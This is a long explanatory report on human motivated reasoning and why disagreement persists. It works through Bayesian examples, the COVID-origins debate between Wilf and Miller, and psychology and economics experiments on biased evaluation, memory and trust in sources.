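# Motivated reasoning and persistent disagreement: how much it explains, and whether arguing with motivated people helps or hurts them

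## The question and the ideas it needs

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes pull their reasoning toward a particular conclusion. Psychologists have looked for it in opinions on topics such as capital punishment, gun control, veganism and climate change. It has become a common explanation for why people who have seen much the same evidence often go on disagreeing for years. This report is about how much of that disagreement it explains, and what happens when someone tries to argue a motivated person out of a belief.

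### A quarrel about COVID-19

Saar Wilf and Peter Miller disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which applies probability theory to disputed questions and had concluded that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Miller, a programmer and physics student, began somewhere between neutral and favourable toward that idea, but his own research left him more than 90% sure that the virus had passed to people from animals instead. Each man staked $100,000, and they argued for 15 hours in front of two scientifically trained judges whom both had accepted (a colleague stood in for Wilf in one session).

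The blogger Scott Alexander watched the whole debate and described it in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024). The two sides drew on largely the same facts. The first officially confirmed patients worked at a Wuhan market that sold wild animals. The city also had a laboratory that specialised in coronaviruses. Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander went from about 50-50 to 90-10 in favour of an animal origin. Wilf moved further towards the laboratory leak, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave it an even higher probability than before.

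Outside experts have not settled the question either. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin, but WHO (2025) kept every hypothesis open because China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of the laboratories' work. The political fight was still going on in July 2026. In NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) the virologist Felicia Goodrum says many virologists worry that the tension over origins, together with funding cuts, is already hindering research on preventing the next pandemic.

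Wilf and Miller both had motives to favor their own side. Wilf had money and the reputation of his method at stake. Miller had staked a large part of his savings, and he was annoyed with bloggers who earned a living from the laboratory theory. An onlooker who sides with the judges may say that Wilf believes what he wants to believe. Wilf's own explanation is that the judges badly overrated the evidence from the market. Choosing between these explanations requires a clearer idea of what a motive is and what reasoning looks like without one.

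### Goals, wishes and limits

Psychologists distinguish between an *accuracy goal*, the aim of reaching whatever conclusion is true, and a *directional goal*, the aim of reaching one particular conclusion. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) counted "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome as a motive. A person can hold both goals strongly at once. For example, a mother reading about a treatment for her child badly wants to know whether it works and also badly wants it to work.

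In this report, *motivated reasoning* means only reasoning in which a directional goal dominates and shifts the conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that this is the usual sense. Some writers use the term more broadly and say that all reasoning is motivated, since accuracy is a goal too.

Its counterpart is *ordinary bounded reasoning*, in which people aim at the truth but have limited time, memory, skill and information. These limits cause plenty of error, and trying harder does not always fix it. Kunda describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions about a stranger thought harder than other people did, but the extra thought made their judgments worse because they let irrelevant details sway them more.

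A motivated reasoner sincerely believes what he says, whereas a liar knows it is false. In Kunda's theory, people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer and do not notice that they selected the material to fit their wish. The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone who finds it easier to convince his partner that a selfish choice was justified once he has convinced himself. In surveys, motivated reasoning and lying are hard to tell apart because some respondents give an *expressive answer*, which they do not sincerely believe but which shows loyalty to their side. A person who has to argue for a position may also end up believing it, which is called *self-persuasion*.

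Confirmation bias is harder to separate from motivated reasoning. It is the habit of seeking out *congenial evidence*, or scrutinizing it less, where congenial evidence is evidence that supports what a person already believes or wants to believe. Belief and desire are different causes, as Francis Bacon recognized in 1620 when he wrote that the mind bends everything to support a settled view "either because it is an accepted belief or because it pleases him". A strong belief is enough by itself to produce the bias. A physicist who reads about a machine that produces more energy than it consumes will look for the mistake, even though she would be delighted if the machine worked. An anxious parent who is sure that a child is ill hears every cough as a symptom, while hoping to be wrong.

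Whether such extra scrutiny is a fault depends on the standard. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one view on which people can reasonably examine unwelcome evidence more severely if they have good grounds for their existing outlook. On a rival view, people should grade a study the same way whatever its result, because the result doesn't affect the study's quality. An experiment can show which standard people follow, but not which one they ought to follow.

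### Bayesian updating

Both sides in the COVID debate used Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much new evidence should change a belief. Changing a belief by that amount is called *Bayesian updating*. The calculation uses the *prior belief*, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true before seeing the evidence, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

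Suppose a villager thinks there is a 20% chance that the village well contains lead. A test kit gives a positive result for 80% of wells with lead and 10% of clean ones. Out of 100 such wells, 20 would contain lead, and 16 of those would test positive. Of the 80 clean wells, 8 would test positive. Wells with lead would therefore account for 16 of the 24 positive results, so if the village well tests positive, the villager should now put the chance of lead at 16/24, or about 67%.

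The same sum is quicker in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The positive result is eight times as likely with lead as without it, so the new odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1.

Rigoli (2026) notes in *Bayes or Pascal?* that most theories of motivated reasoning are verbal, but Bayes' rule offers a way to express a wish mathematically. In Thaler's (2020) model, from *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, a motivated reasoner updates as if she had received two signals: the real one and an imaginary one that favours the answer she would like. The imaginary signal has a weight, and if that weight is zero, she is an ordinary Bayesian. She also behaves like one on any question where neither answer pleases her more.

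Suppose the well's owner is such a person, and her imaginary signal is four times as likely if the well is clean. The positive test raises her odds of lead from 1:4 to 2:1, and the imaginary signal then lowers them to 1:2, or 33%. Two of her neighbours also reach 33%, though neither wishes for a particular answer. One thought lead very unlikely from the start. The other distrusts the kit and thinks it gives a positive result for 40% of clean wells, so for him the result only doubles the odds.

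| Villager | Odds of lead before the test | Effect of the positive result | Effect of a wish | Belief after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with no stake | 1 to 4 | × 8 | none | 67% |
| Neighbour who thought lead very unlikely | 1 to 16 | × 8 | none | 33% |
| Neighbour who distrusts the kit | 1 to 4 | × 2 | none | 33% |
| Owner of the well | 1 to 4 | × 8 | ÷ 4 | 33% |

A visitor who hears only the final opinions cannot pick out the owner. This problem is called *observational equivalence*, which means that two explanations predict the same data, so we cannot use the data to choose between them. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most research on climate opinion has the same problem. A sceptic may end up with the same belief whether she dismisses a scientific report because she wants it to be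 wrong or because her *source trust* (her estimate of how likely the source is to report the truth) is low.

The COVID debate had the same structure. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked from the laboratory, the chance that the first known cases would turn up at that market was about 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that this was only half of the calculation, because the rule uses the ratio between the chance of the evidence under an animal origin and its chance under a leak. He put the chance that an outbreak from animals would start at a market below 3%, and the chance that a leaked virus would surface at this one at 1% or more, because it was so busy. On his figures the market evidence multiplies the odds of an animal origin by less than three, while on Miller's the factor could be in the thousands. Both men applied the rule but still disagreed, because they put different numbers into it.

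They were not unusual. Alexander compared six people's calculations for the debate. Miller's most extreme odds were a joke, according to Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, but even without Miller's calculations the results differed by a factor of about ten million. By contrast, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal Bayesians cannot go on disagreeing if they share the same priors and know each other's opinions, a result discussed in Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*.

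### Three claims that people run together

Talk about motivated reasoning tends to slide between three claims:

- Motives sometimes bend beliefs.
- Motives are the main reason why disagreement lasts.
- Argument cannot reach motivated people.

*Why Arguments Almost Never Work* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, repeats a mentor's saying that the only point of giving arguments is to convince graduate students who have not yet picked a side. It adds that motivated reasoning will probably block persuasion with anyone who already disagrees. The COVID debate fits the saying well enough. Alexander had no side and moved a long way, while Wilf had an *entrenched position* and did not come round. An entrenched position is a belief held with confidence over a long time and important to the person who holds it. But Wilf is only one case, and it isn't clear that a wish kept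 him from changing his mind.

One good experiment could establish that motives sometimes bend beliefs. To show that they are the main reason for lasting disagreement, we would also need to know how much of it they explain. In the village, the owner's wish moves her a long way, from 67% to 33%, but without it two of the three dissenters would still be at 33%. Motives could bend beliefs every day and still account for a small part of what divides people, if most of the division comes from different starting points and different trust in sources.

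In the same example, argument can still reach motivated people. Despite her wish, the owner moved toward the evidence, from 20% to 33%. If the village had a better test, one that is positive for 80% of wells with lead and only 1% of clean ones, a positive result would move the neighbour with no stake to 95% and the owner to 83%. Her wish would be as strong as before but would have much less effect on her final belief. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, concludes from his model that information limits how far a wish can distort a belief, and that precise information would bring motivated people closer together. Kunda had made a similar point without a formal model, that people facing strong arguments often have to accept conclusions they dislike. So argument could be a good remedy for a disagreement even if motives were its main cause. These conclusions depend on the wish having a limited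 strength. If the wish grew along with the evidence, better evidence might not reduce its effect, and only experiments can show which kind of wish people have.

It is also a mistake to infer a motive from a failed argument. The neighbour who distrusts the kit will dismiss a second result from it and may look stubborn, but he needs a result from a different laboratory. Druckman and McGrath conclude that, in practice, persuading a directional reasoner requires changing or satisfying his motive, while persuading an accuracy-minded sceptic requires meeting his standards of credibility.

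### What counts as help or harm

A person who hears an argument against one of their beliefs may move toward the argument, keep the same view, or become more convinced of the belief, which is called *backfire*. *Attitude polarization* occurs when two opposed groups see the same evidence and move further apart. In *parallel updating*, both groups move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains even though everyone has learned something.

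These terms describe how people's beliefs change, but changing a belief does not always benefit the person who holds it. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about global warming. Judged by openness to new information, both groups did well, but they ended up further from the truth. We therefore need separate measures of whether argument helps or hurts a person, and four are enough.

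**Accuracy of the belief.** This measures whether arguing moves a person's belief closer to the truth or further from it. It is the simplest measure but often the hardest to apply, because in many lasting disputes nobody can yet check who is right.

**Fit between confidence and evidence.** A person can be right for a bad reason, or with far more confidence than the evidence supports. In surveys, people express firmer belief in climate change on unusually warm days. That moves doubters toward the scientific consensus, but one warm day is very weak evidence about the climate, and a cold week could undo the change. Accuracy and fit can also improve together. Kunda reports a study in which people who expected to justify their judgments predicted strangers' answers to a personality test more accurately and less overconfidently than others did.

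**Relations with the other side.** People argue with spouses, colleagues and fellow citizens they have to keep dealing with. Scientific American's *'Persuasion Fatigue' Is a Unique Form of Social Frustration* describes how the frustration of repeatedly failing to convince someone can cloud the arguer's judgment and damage the relationship. This can happen even when the arguer is right.

**Ability to reason about the matter later.** An argument may leave a person better able to weigh new evidence, or it may only give them better arguments for the view they already hold. Reasoning skill alone doesn't determine which happens. Hutmacher and colleagues find that the research is split, with some studies linking stronger scientific reasoning to less motivated reasoning and others finding that able people use their ability to defend what they already think. The test is whether the person can now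 say what evidence would change their mind, and would notice it if they saw it.

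## How a wish can shape a belief

In the village example, the well owner's wish divided her odds of lead by four, but that doesn't explain how a wish has this effect. According to Kunda, people who want a particular answer reason through the same steps as people who don't. They look for evidence, check it, search their memories and decide which sources to believe. But at each step, someone who wants a particular answer favors the material and rules of inference that are likely to produce it.

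Researchers have run experiments on all four steps. Most of these experiments show that people favor evidence that suits them. It is harder to show that a wish is the reason, because people who want something to be true usually believe it already.

### Looking for evidence

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, let students choose which arguments to read. The students came from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University, 126 in one experiment and 136 in another. Each student first answered questions about affirmative action or gun control, then saw a computer grid of 16 hidden arguments on that issue. Labels named the group behind each argument, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party, and the researchers had already told the students where each group stood. The researchers let the students open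 eight arguments and told them to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to others.

Despite the instructions, participants tended to seek out arguments from their own side. The finding matters because earlier psychological evidence for selective exposure was mixed, and Taber and Lodge remark that social scientists believed in it more firmly than the experiments justified. But the source labels allow an explanation that doesn't involve motivated reasoning. A student who thinks that the National Rifle Association misuses statistics has a reason to skip its arguments whether or not she has any wish about gun control.

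### Checking it

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave everyone the same evidence instead of letting them choose it. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. For each study, the students saw a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms of it. They rated how well each study had been done from −8 to 8.

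| Study | Average rating by supporters | Average rating by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Found that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Found that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.1 points higher than the other. Opponents rated both studies low, but still rated the one that agreed with them 1.8 points higher. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points, so this part of the result is reliable.

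The experiment became famous for a different finding, that the students' opinions polarized. When Lord and his colleagues asked the students how their opinions had changed, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of it and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The evidence for this polarization is much weaker, because the students were judging their own change, and Guess and Coppock found no replication in which comparing opinions before and after the evidence showed polarization. The original experiment also had no group that read something different, so it could not show what the mixed evidence had caused. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate opinions extreme, but not often.

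Kunda pointed out that when the students had seen only a study's result, both sides reported moving toward it. The two sides diverged after they read the details and criticisms. She took this to mean that people refute unwelcome evidence when they can and otherwise accept it. The replication gives this reading little support, because supporters who had seen only the result against deterrence did not report moving toward it, and neither did opponents who had seen only the result in favor.

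Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, search harder for refutations, and judge those arguments weaker. Taber and Lodge had their students rate eight arguments from real interest groups, four on each side, which the researchers had edited to similar length and complexity. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside. Students with strong views and a good knowledge of politics still rated their own side's arguments stronger.

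All of these researchers sorted people by what they already thought, so they could not separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief. Kunda came closer in a 1987 study, which found that people doubted an article when it threatened them personally. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, heavy and light consumers did not differ, although the men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the danger as minor.

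In two studies from the 1980s that Kunda reviews, researchers gave people a laboratory test for an enzyme deficiency that does not exist. People told they had it considered the condition less serious, and the test less accurate, than people told they did not. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) cites further work on such reactions by Ditto and Lopez (1992) for the general rule that people are less skeptical of information they want to believe. Prior beliefs could also explain these reactions, since most students think they are healthier than average, and someone who has always felt well has some reason to doubt a test that says otherwise.

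### Remembering

People remember far more than they can bring to mind at once, so a selective search can produce a one-sided case from true memories. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to think that introverts do better in life and others to think that extraverts do, then asked them to recall their own past behavior. People who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and in a second study they recalled them faster.

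In another experiment, people who had learned that brushing their teeth was bad for them reported having brushed less often in recent weeks than people who had learned that it was good for them. Few people count how often they brush, so those who now thought of brushing as harmful may have inferred the answer from that opinion, without any bias in memory. Economists have since studied motivated memory too, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) lists several of their experiments, including one by Zimmermann (2020).

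### Deciding what to trust

A second report adds as much evidence as the first only if the two are independent. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) tested whether people are quicker to treat repeated news as independent when it is good than when it is bad. Participants took a short IQ test and then received two messages about whether they had scored in the top half. The first message gave them a report that was right two times out of three. The second was equally likely to repeat that report or give a separate one, and participants did not know which.

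If the two messages agree, they are more likely to come from the same report. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the second contains anything new falls from 50% to between 25% and 40%, depending on how confident the person was beforehand. Participants generally overestimated this chance. After adjusting for the correct answer in each case, Bolte and Fan found that estimates were about 4 percentage points higher after two favorable messages than after two unfavorable ones. The difference disappeared in a comparison group whose messages were about a random draw of balls instead of the test. Since the calculation was the same in both groups, this is good evidence that wishes affected the estimates. The effect was small, though, and participants updated their beliefs about their own scores about equally in response to good and bad news.

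People may also have to choose between two explanations of the same evidence. Qiao studied this with urns of colored balls. In one problem, a computer picks one of two carts and then picks Urn X or Urn Y from that cart, with equal chances at each step. In Cart A, 70% of the balls in Urn X and 25% of those in Urn Y are purple. In Cart B, the figures are 35% and 85%. A participant sees one ball from the chosen urn, without knowing which cart the urn came from, and estimates the chance that it is an Urn X.

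Suppose the ball is purple. The chance of X is 74% if the ball came from Cart A and 29% if it came from Cart B. A Bayesian considers both carts and estimates 49%. Some people pick the cart that best fits the ball and ignore the other. Cart B contains more purple balls, so they estimate 29%. But if a wish tips them toward Cart A, their estimate jumps to 74%, while the same wish might move the Bayesian only slightly.

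Qiao gave 193 students a reason to wish for X by paying them about 13 cents more each time the urn was an X. In a separate block of problems, both urns paid the same. The extra payment raised the students' estimates of X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.5 points among the more than 60% of students who averaged over the carts, and 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who relied on the best-fitting cart. The students could not have had opinions about the urns beforehand, so earlier beliefs cannot explain the shift. Wishing seems to shift beliefs much more in people who commit to one story at a time, at least when a second story is available.

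### The need for a justification

In Kunda's theory, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that they think would persuade a neutral observer. The theory therefore predicts that when the evidence is clear, people will accept an unwelcome conclusion, or at most adjust it slightly in their favor.

Several of the experiments she reviews fit that prediction. In one, people watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Some expected to be his partner in a later game and others expected to play against him. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did. They found reasons to discount his score, giving more weight to luck and rating the average student as better at the quiz than the partners did. But they still rated him above average, because a perfect score is hard to explain away completely.

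Sports fans behave similarly. After a defeat, supporters of the losing team lost some faith in it. Their faith recovered when the experimenter reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, which gave them an excuse they could take seriously.

People with almost no information can't build a case for what they wish were true. People who expect to go on a date with someone usually like that person more than they otherwise would, but this effect was missing in an experiment where they knew only the person's tastes in things like food and colors. So wishes should have the most influence where evidence is plentiful but open to interpretation, as it is in most political disputes. Taber and Lodge similarly predicted that well-informed people would be more biased than others because they know more counterarguments.

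Kunda also suspected that wanting to be accurate could make someone more biased if they already want a particular answer. A person with a lot to lose from a mistake thinks harder, and may therefore find better excuses for believing what they want. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this.

The constraint can fail because it depends on what the person finds reasonable. Someone who considers all official statistics fraudulent can dismiss evidence that would force most people to change their minds.

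### Rigoli's two stages

Rigoli models belief as an unconscious decision in two stages. The first stage is ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives each hypothesis a probability. In the second, the mind works out the expected value to the person of accepting each hypothesis, and the one with the highest value becomes the conscious belief.

In his example, a person considers whether the climate is changing dramatically or the whole idea is a hoax. The first stage gives climate change a probability of only 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 to this person if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value is:

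10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

Accepting the hoax hypothesis has an expected value of 2, compared with 3.6 for accepting climate change. The person therefore believes in climate change, although the first stage made the hoax four times as probable. In the model, confidence is the difference between the two values, here 1.6. It can rise because the evidence has improved or because the belief has become more rewarding.

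Rigoli compares the process to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward for believing, if God exists, is infinite. Rigoli suggests that people make bets like this all the time without knowing it.

In this model, a belief can be almost immune to evidence. Suppose accepting the hoax hypothesis is worth 2 whether it is true or false. If p is the probability of climate change, accepting climate change is worth 2 + 8p, which is more than 2 for any p above zero. Evidence against climate change would make this person less confident, but they would still accept it unless p fell to zero.

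An accuracy goal restores the influence of evidence. Rigoli represents this goal as an extra reward for being right, whichever hypothesis is true. If that reward is 3, accepting climate change is worth 13 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.2, and accepting the hoax hypothesis is worth 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.4. The person now believes the hoax hypothesis, which is the more probable one. Rigoli also limits how much any reward can count. Without that limit, the model would imply that an offer of a billion dollars could make someone believe that Vladimir Putin is the president of the United States.

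In this model, the rewards that shape a belief come only from holding it, not from its being true. An oil executive may hope that the climate is stable, but that hope has no effect on her belief if she would be equally glad of a stable climate whatever she believed. Rigoli counts this in the model's favor, because studies of whether people overestimate the chance of good outcomes have had mixed results, while the consequences of a wrong judgment seem to have a more consistent effect.

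Rigoli's main example of how the harm from an error can affect belief is an experiment about an orchard where some apples are poisonous. Participants estimated how likely it was that a child who often picked apples there would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their answer by building a fence than when he could do nothing. On Rigoli's account, the danger seemed more probable because false reassurance could do serious harm. But participants might also have exaggerated to get the fence built, without believing their higher estimates.

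### Little's related beliefs

Rigoli's believer needs no justification at all, which makes the model hard to square with Kunda's constraint. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, offers one that is closer to her theory. In his model, a person settles on the set of conclusions that maximizes:

log(probability of the conclusions, given the evidence) + value of holding them

The first term is the accuracy goal, which penalizes implausible conclusions, and the second is the wish. Little assumes that people have wishes about only a few core beliefs, such as their own ability or the merits of a politician they like. But they also want their conclusions to fit together, so a distorted core belief will distort related beliefs, even those they have no wish about.

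He gives the example of a newspaper which reports that a politician has abused her office. The story could be damning because she behaved badly, because the newspaper is biased against her, or because the reporter made an honest mistake. Suppose that a reader starts at zero on all three, is equally unsure about each, and reads a story that is 3 points worse than expected. A neutral reader divides the 3 points equally between the explanations. A supporter whose wish is worth 1.5 for each point of the politician's performance reaches a different conclusion:

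| Conclusion after reading the story | Neutral reader | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion of the politician | −1 | 0 |
| Points put down to the newspaper's bias | 1 | 1.5 |
| Points put down to honest error | 1 | 1.5 |

The supporter keeps his opinion of the politician and thinks worse of the newspaper than the neutral reader does. He has no wish to believe the newspaper is biased, but once he has decided that the politician did nothing wrong, only bias or error can explain the story.

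The distortion equals the strength of the wish multiplied by the uncertainty that remains after the evidence, measured as a variance. In the example, that is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 point. Suppose both readers had been much surer from the start that the newspaper was fair and careful, with a tenth of the variance on bias and on error. The neutral reader would then have lowered his opinion of the politician by 2.5 points and the supporter by 2.25, so the same wish would have shifted the conclusion by only a quarter of a point. This is Kunda's prediction about clear evidence in mathematical form. It applies only if the evidence is clear to the reader, which it isn't for someone who distrusts the newspaper.

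When the next story appears, the supporter begins with less trust in the newspaper. Little points out that a researcher who measures the supporter's opinions at that moment will find a prior belief that explains why he dismisses the story, and may conclude that no wish was involved. If the supporter later lost all interest in the politician, his distrust could remain and keep him disagreeing with other readers. Anyone estimating how much disagreement comes from motives has to decide how to count a case like his.

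### Why people reason this way

A habit of believing what is convenient ought to lead to bad decisions, so its existence calls for an explanation.

People may come to believe what they wish were true because it comforts them, and experiments give this some support. People who freely agree to argue against their own opinion tend to persuade themselves, but Kunda reports that they don't if they take a tranquilizer or have another way to feel good about themselves. Unpleasant feelings therefore seem to be part of the cause, and changing their minds is one way people get rid of them. Comfort doesn't easily explain why some successful people are convinced that they were merely lucky and will soon be found out. To fit them into his model, Little has to assume that they dislike thinking too highly of themselves.

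Another explanation is that people deceive themselves to deceive others. Liars risk giving themselves away and being punished. A person who believes a convenient falsehood shows fewer signs of lying and can expect more forgiveness if the truth comes out. Rigoli describes this evolutionary theory as compatible with his model, in which an unconscious first stage assesses the facts fairly but only the convenient conclusion reaches consciousness.

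Group loyalty works in a similar way, but the reward is acceptance. Rigoli imagines a woman named Sally whose friends ridicule anyone who worries about the climate. An interview with a respected climatologist raises her unconscious estimate of the probability of climate change, yet she ends up believing it is false because she wants her friends to admire her. Her opinion has practically no effect on the climate, but she would face her friends' contempt every time she saw them.

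In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Wentworth objects that social explanations cover only some everyday cases. He describes playing a computer game at 10 pm and persuading himself that half an hour less sleep will do no harm, with nobody else there to convince. He also points to people who have plainly done wrong and invent a story in which they are blameless, when an apology would have made others think better of them. Here the habit harms the person socially, the opposite of what a social explanation would predict. The objection is fair, but a few examples cannot settle the question, because a habit of self-justification could help people on average and still hurt them when an apology would have worked better.

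His alternative is that motivated reasoning is a by-product of the way the human mind developed. An old, short-sighted part of the mind looks for whatever will feel good soon, while a newer part plans for the long term. The old part tries out thoughts until it finds one that the newer part will accept, such as "this turn is a bad place to stop the game." One reader replied that this doesn't explain gamblers who overrate their next lottery ticket, since they seem to get no quick reward unless the belief itself is pleasant.

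Other replies to Wentworth do without the two planners. They propose that the brain learns which thoughts to have much as it learns which actions to take, by repeating what led to a reward. A thought that feels bad becomes less likely to return, whether or not it is true. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post, explains why this cannot apply to everything the brain does. If seeing a lion is unpleasant and the visual system learned from reward, people would learn not to see lions, and the lions would eat them. So perception has to work differently. But turning your head to check whether a yellow shape is a lion is an action, and people can learn from reward not to take it. The post compares this to people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and learn to avoid opening the program that would tell them, even though they can't train themselves to believe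 that the taxes are paid.

Of these explanations, reward learning covers the most cases, because comfort, approval and another hour of a game can all act as rewards. It also explains beliefs that harm the person in the long run, since people learn more easily from quick rewards. But almost any belief can be described as rewarding after the fact, so to test the theory, a researcher would have to say in advance which thoughts a person finds rewarding. The social theory is easier to test, because it predicts that people will deceive themselves more when they expect to have to persuade someone.

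### The size of the classic pattern

Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Supporters of each party considered the other party's voters substantially more biased than their own. To find out which side was more biased, the researchers combined 51 experiments with a total of 18,815 participants. They included only experiments in which people judged material that was the same except for its political slant. Some, like the death penalty experiment, varied a study's results but not its methods. Others varied only which party a policy came from.

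On average, people judged the material more favorably when it suited their politics (r = .245). This is a small to medium effect. Whether the material suited their politics accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's judgments (r² = .06). The correlation was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The effects varied widely, from almost nothing in some experiments to .696 in one where Democrats and Republicans judged a welfare policy by the party that supported it. The experiment by Lord and colleagues, the most famous demonstration, found an effect of .643, which is far above the average and so exaggerates the usual effect. Nine unpublished studies averaged .139, compared with .266 for the published ones, which suggests that the published literature also somewhat overstates the effect.

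The cause of the pattern is still disputed. Ditto and colleagues interpret it as a bias, but they acknowledge that such experiments have never been able to rule out prior beliefs completely as the cause. A supporter of the death penalty may suspect a mistake in a study that finds no deterrence even if they don't care which answer turns out to be right, just as the physicist does when reading about an impossible machine.

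## How honest reasoners with limited information stay divided

People who want only the truth can stay divided for years. They still have to decide whom to trust and what a piece of evidence means, and they do it with imperfect memories and a small share of the available information.

### Trust in a source

Suppose two residents disagree about whether their town's new bypass has reduced traffic. The believer thinks there is an 80% chance that it has, and the skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither wants a particular answer to be true. Both start reading a columnist they know nothing about. They think he is equally likely to be a careful reporter who gets such questions right 90% of the time or someone who dislikes the town council so much that he always writes that its projects have failed.

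The columnist writes that the bypass has failed. If it had worked, a careful columnist would have written this 10% of the time and a slanted one every time, an average of 55%. If it had failed, the figures would be 90% and 100%, an average of 95%. Both readers therefore multiply their odds that the bypass worked by 55/95.

The column also changes how much they trust the columnist. Given her view of the bypass, the believer expected a careful columnist to write such a column only 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). A slanted columnist would always write it, so she now suspects this one is slanted. The skeptic expected a careful columnist to write it 74% of the time, so his trust in the columnist falls much less.

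| | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bypass worked, before the column | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the bypass worked, after the column | 70% | 13% |
| Chance that the columnist is careful, before the column | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the columnist is careful, after the column | 21% | 43% |

Both readers moved toward the column's position, but they now disagree about how reliable the columnist is. Suppose his next column reports that a new bus lane has failed, and both readers had put the chance that the lane works at 50%. After reading it, the believer puts the chance at 45% and the skeptic at 39%, so the same column has made them disagree about a question on which they had agreed.

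More bad news about the bypass doesn't bring their views together either. The believer's confidence falls to 69% after the second negative column and then rises. Even a careful reporter makes a mistake one time in ten, so as the negative columns continue without exception, she increasingly suspects that the columnist is slanted. After ten negative columns, each based on a new traffic count, she is back at 75% and the skeptic is at 16%. A single favorable column would completely restore both readers' trust in the columnist, because a slanted one would never write it. Druckman and McGrath note that real sources can gain credibility this way, for instance when a liberal outlet criticizes a Democrat.

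Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, defend judging a source by whether you agree with it, though the practice may look like a bias. They use an example from the political scientists Gerber and Green. A supervisor reviews an employee's work, talks to a dozen of his co-workers and concludes that he is doing a bad job. Then one more co-worker says that he is very capable. The supervisor had no earlier reason to trust this co-worker less than the others, but she can sensibly conclude that the co-worker is a poor judge of colleagues or saw the employee on a good day.

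People do seem to reason this way about sources in general. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable after the sources made claims the participants expected. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, participants learned to ignore useless sources and to believe the opposite of what reliably wrong sources said. They could also detect biased sources, though less well than an ideal reasoner would.

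In real disputes, people rarely start with equal trust in a source. Druckman and McGrath point out that politicians and interest groups portray climate scientists as neutral when the findings suit them and as chasing funding when they don't. People who have mostly heard the first portrayal will trust scientists more than people who have mostly heard the second. But distrust of an outlet doesn't always extend to everything it reports. *Scientific Evidence and Belief Updating in Polarized Media Environments*, by Bertoni, Falco and colleagues, describes a large Italian survey experiment that gave people scientific evidence about controversial reforms. Their beliefs became more accurate, and the political alignment of the outlet that carried the evidence made little difference.

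### What the evidence means

The readers of the column moved in the same direction, but honest reasoners can also move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when this can happen in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is in the stronger position. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

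Alice and Bob disagree about a fact that connects the evidence to the question. Without such a fact, people who agree about how the evidence comes about and differ only in what they thought likely beforehand cannot move in opposite directions. Suppose a high cholesterol reading is more common with Disease 1 than with Disease 2. Any doctor who accepts this must become more confident of Disease 1 after seeing one. Now suppose high cholesterol is evidence for Disease 1 when the patient's blood sugar is low and for Disease 2 when it is high. Two doctors who expect different blood sugar levels can then each become surer of their original diagnosis after seeing the same cholesterol reading.

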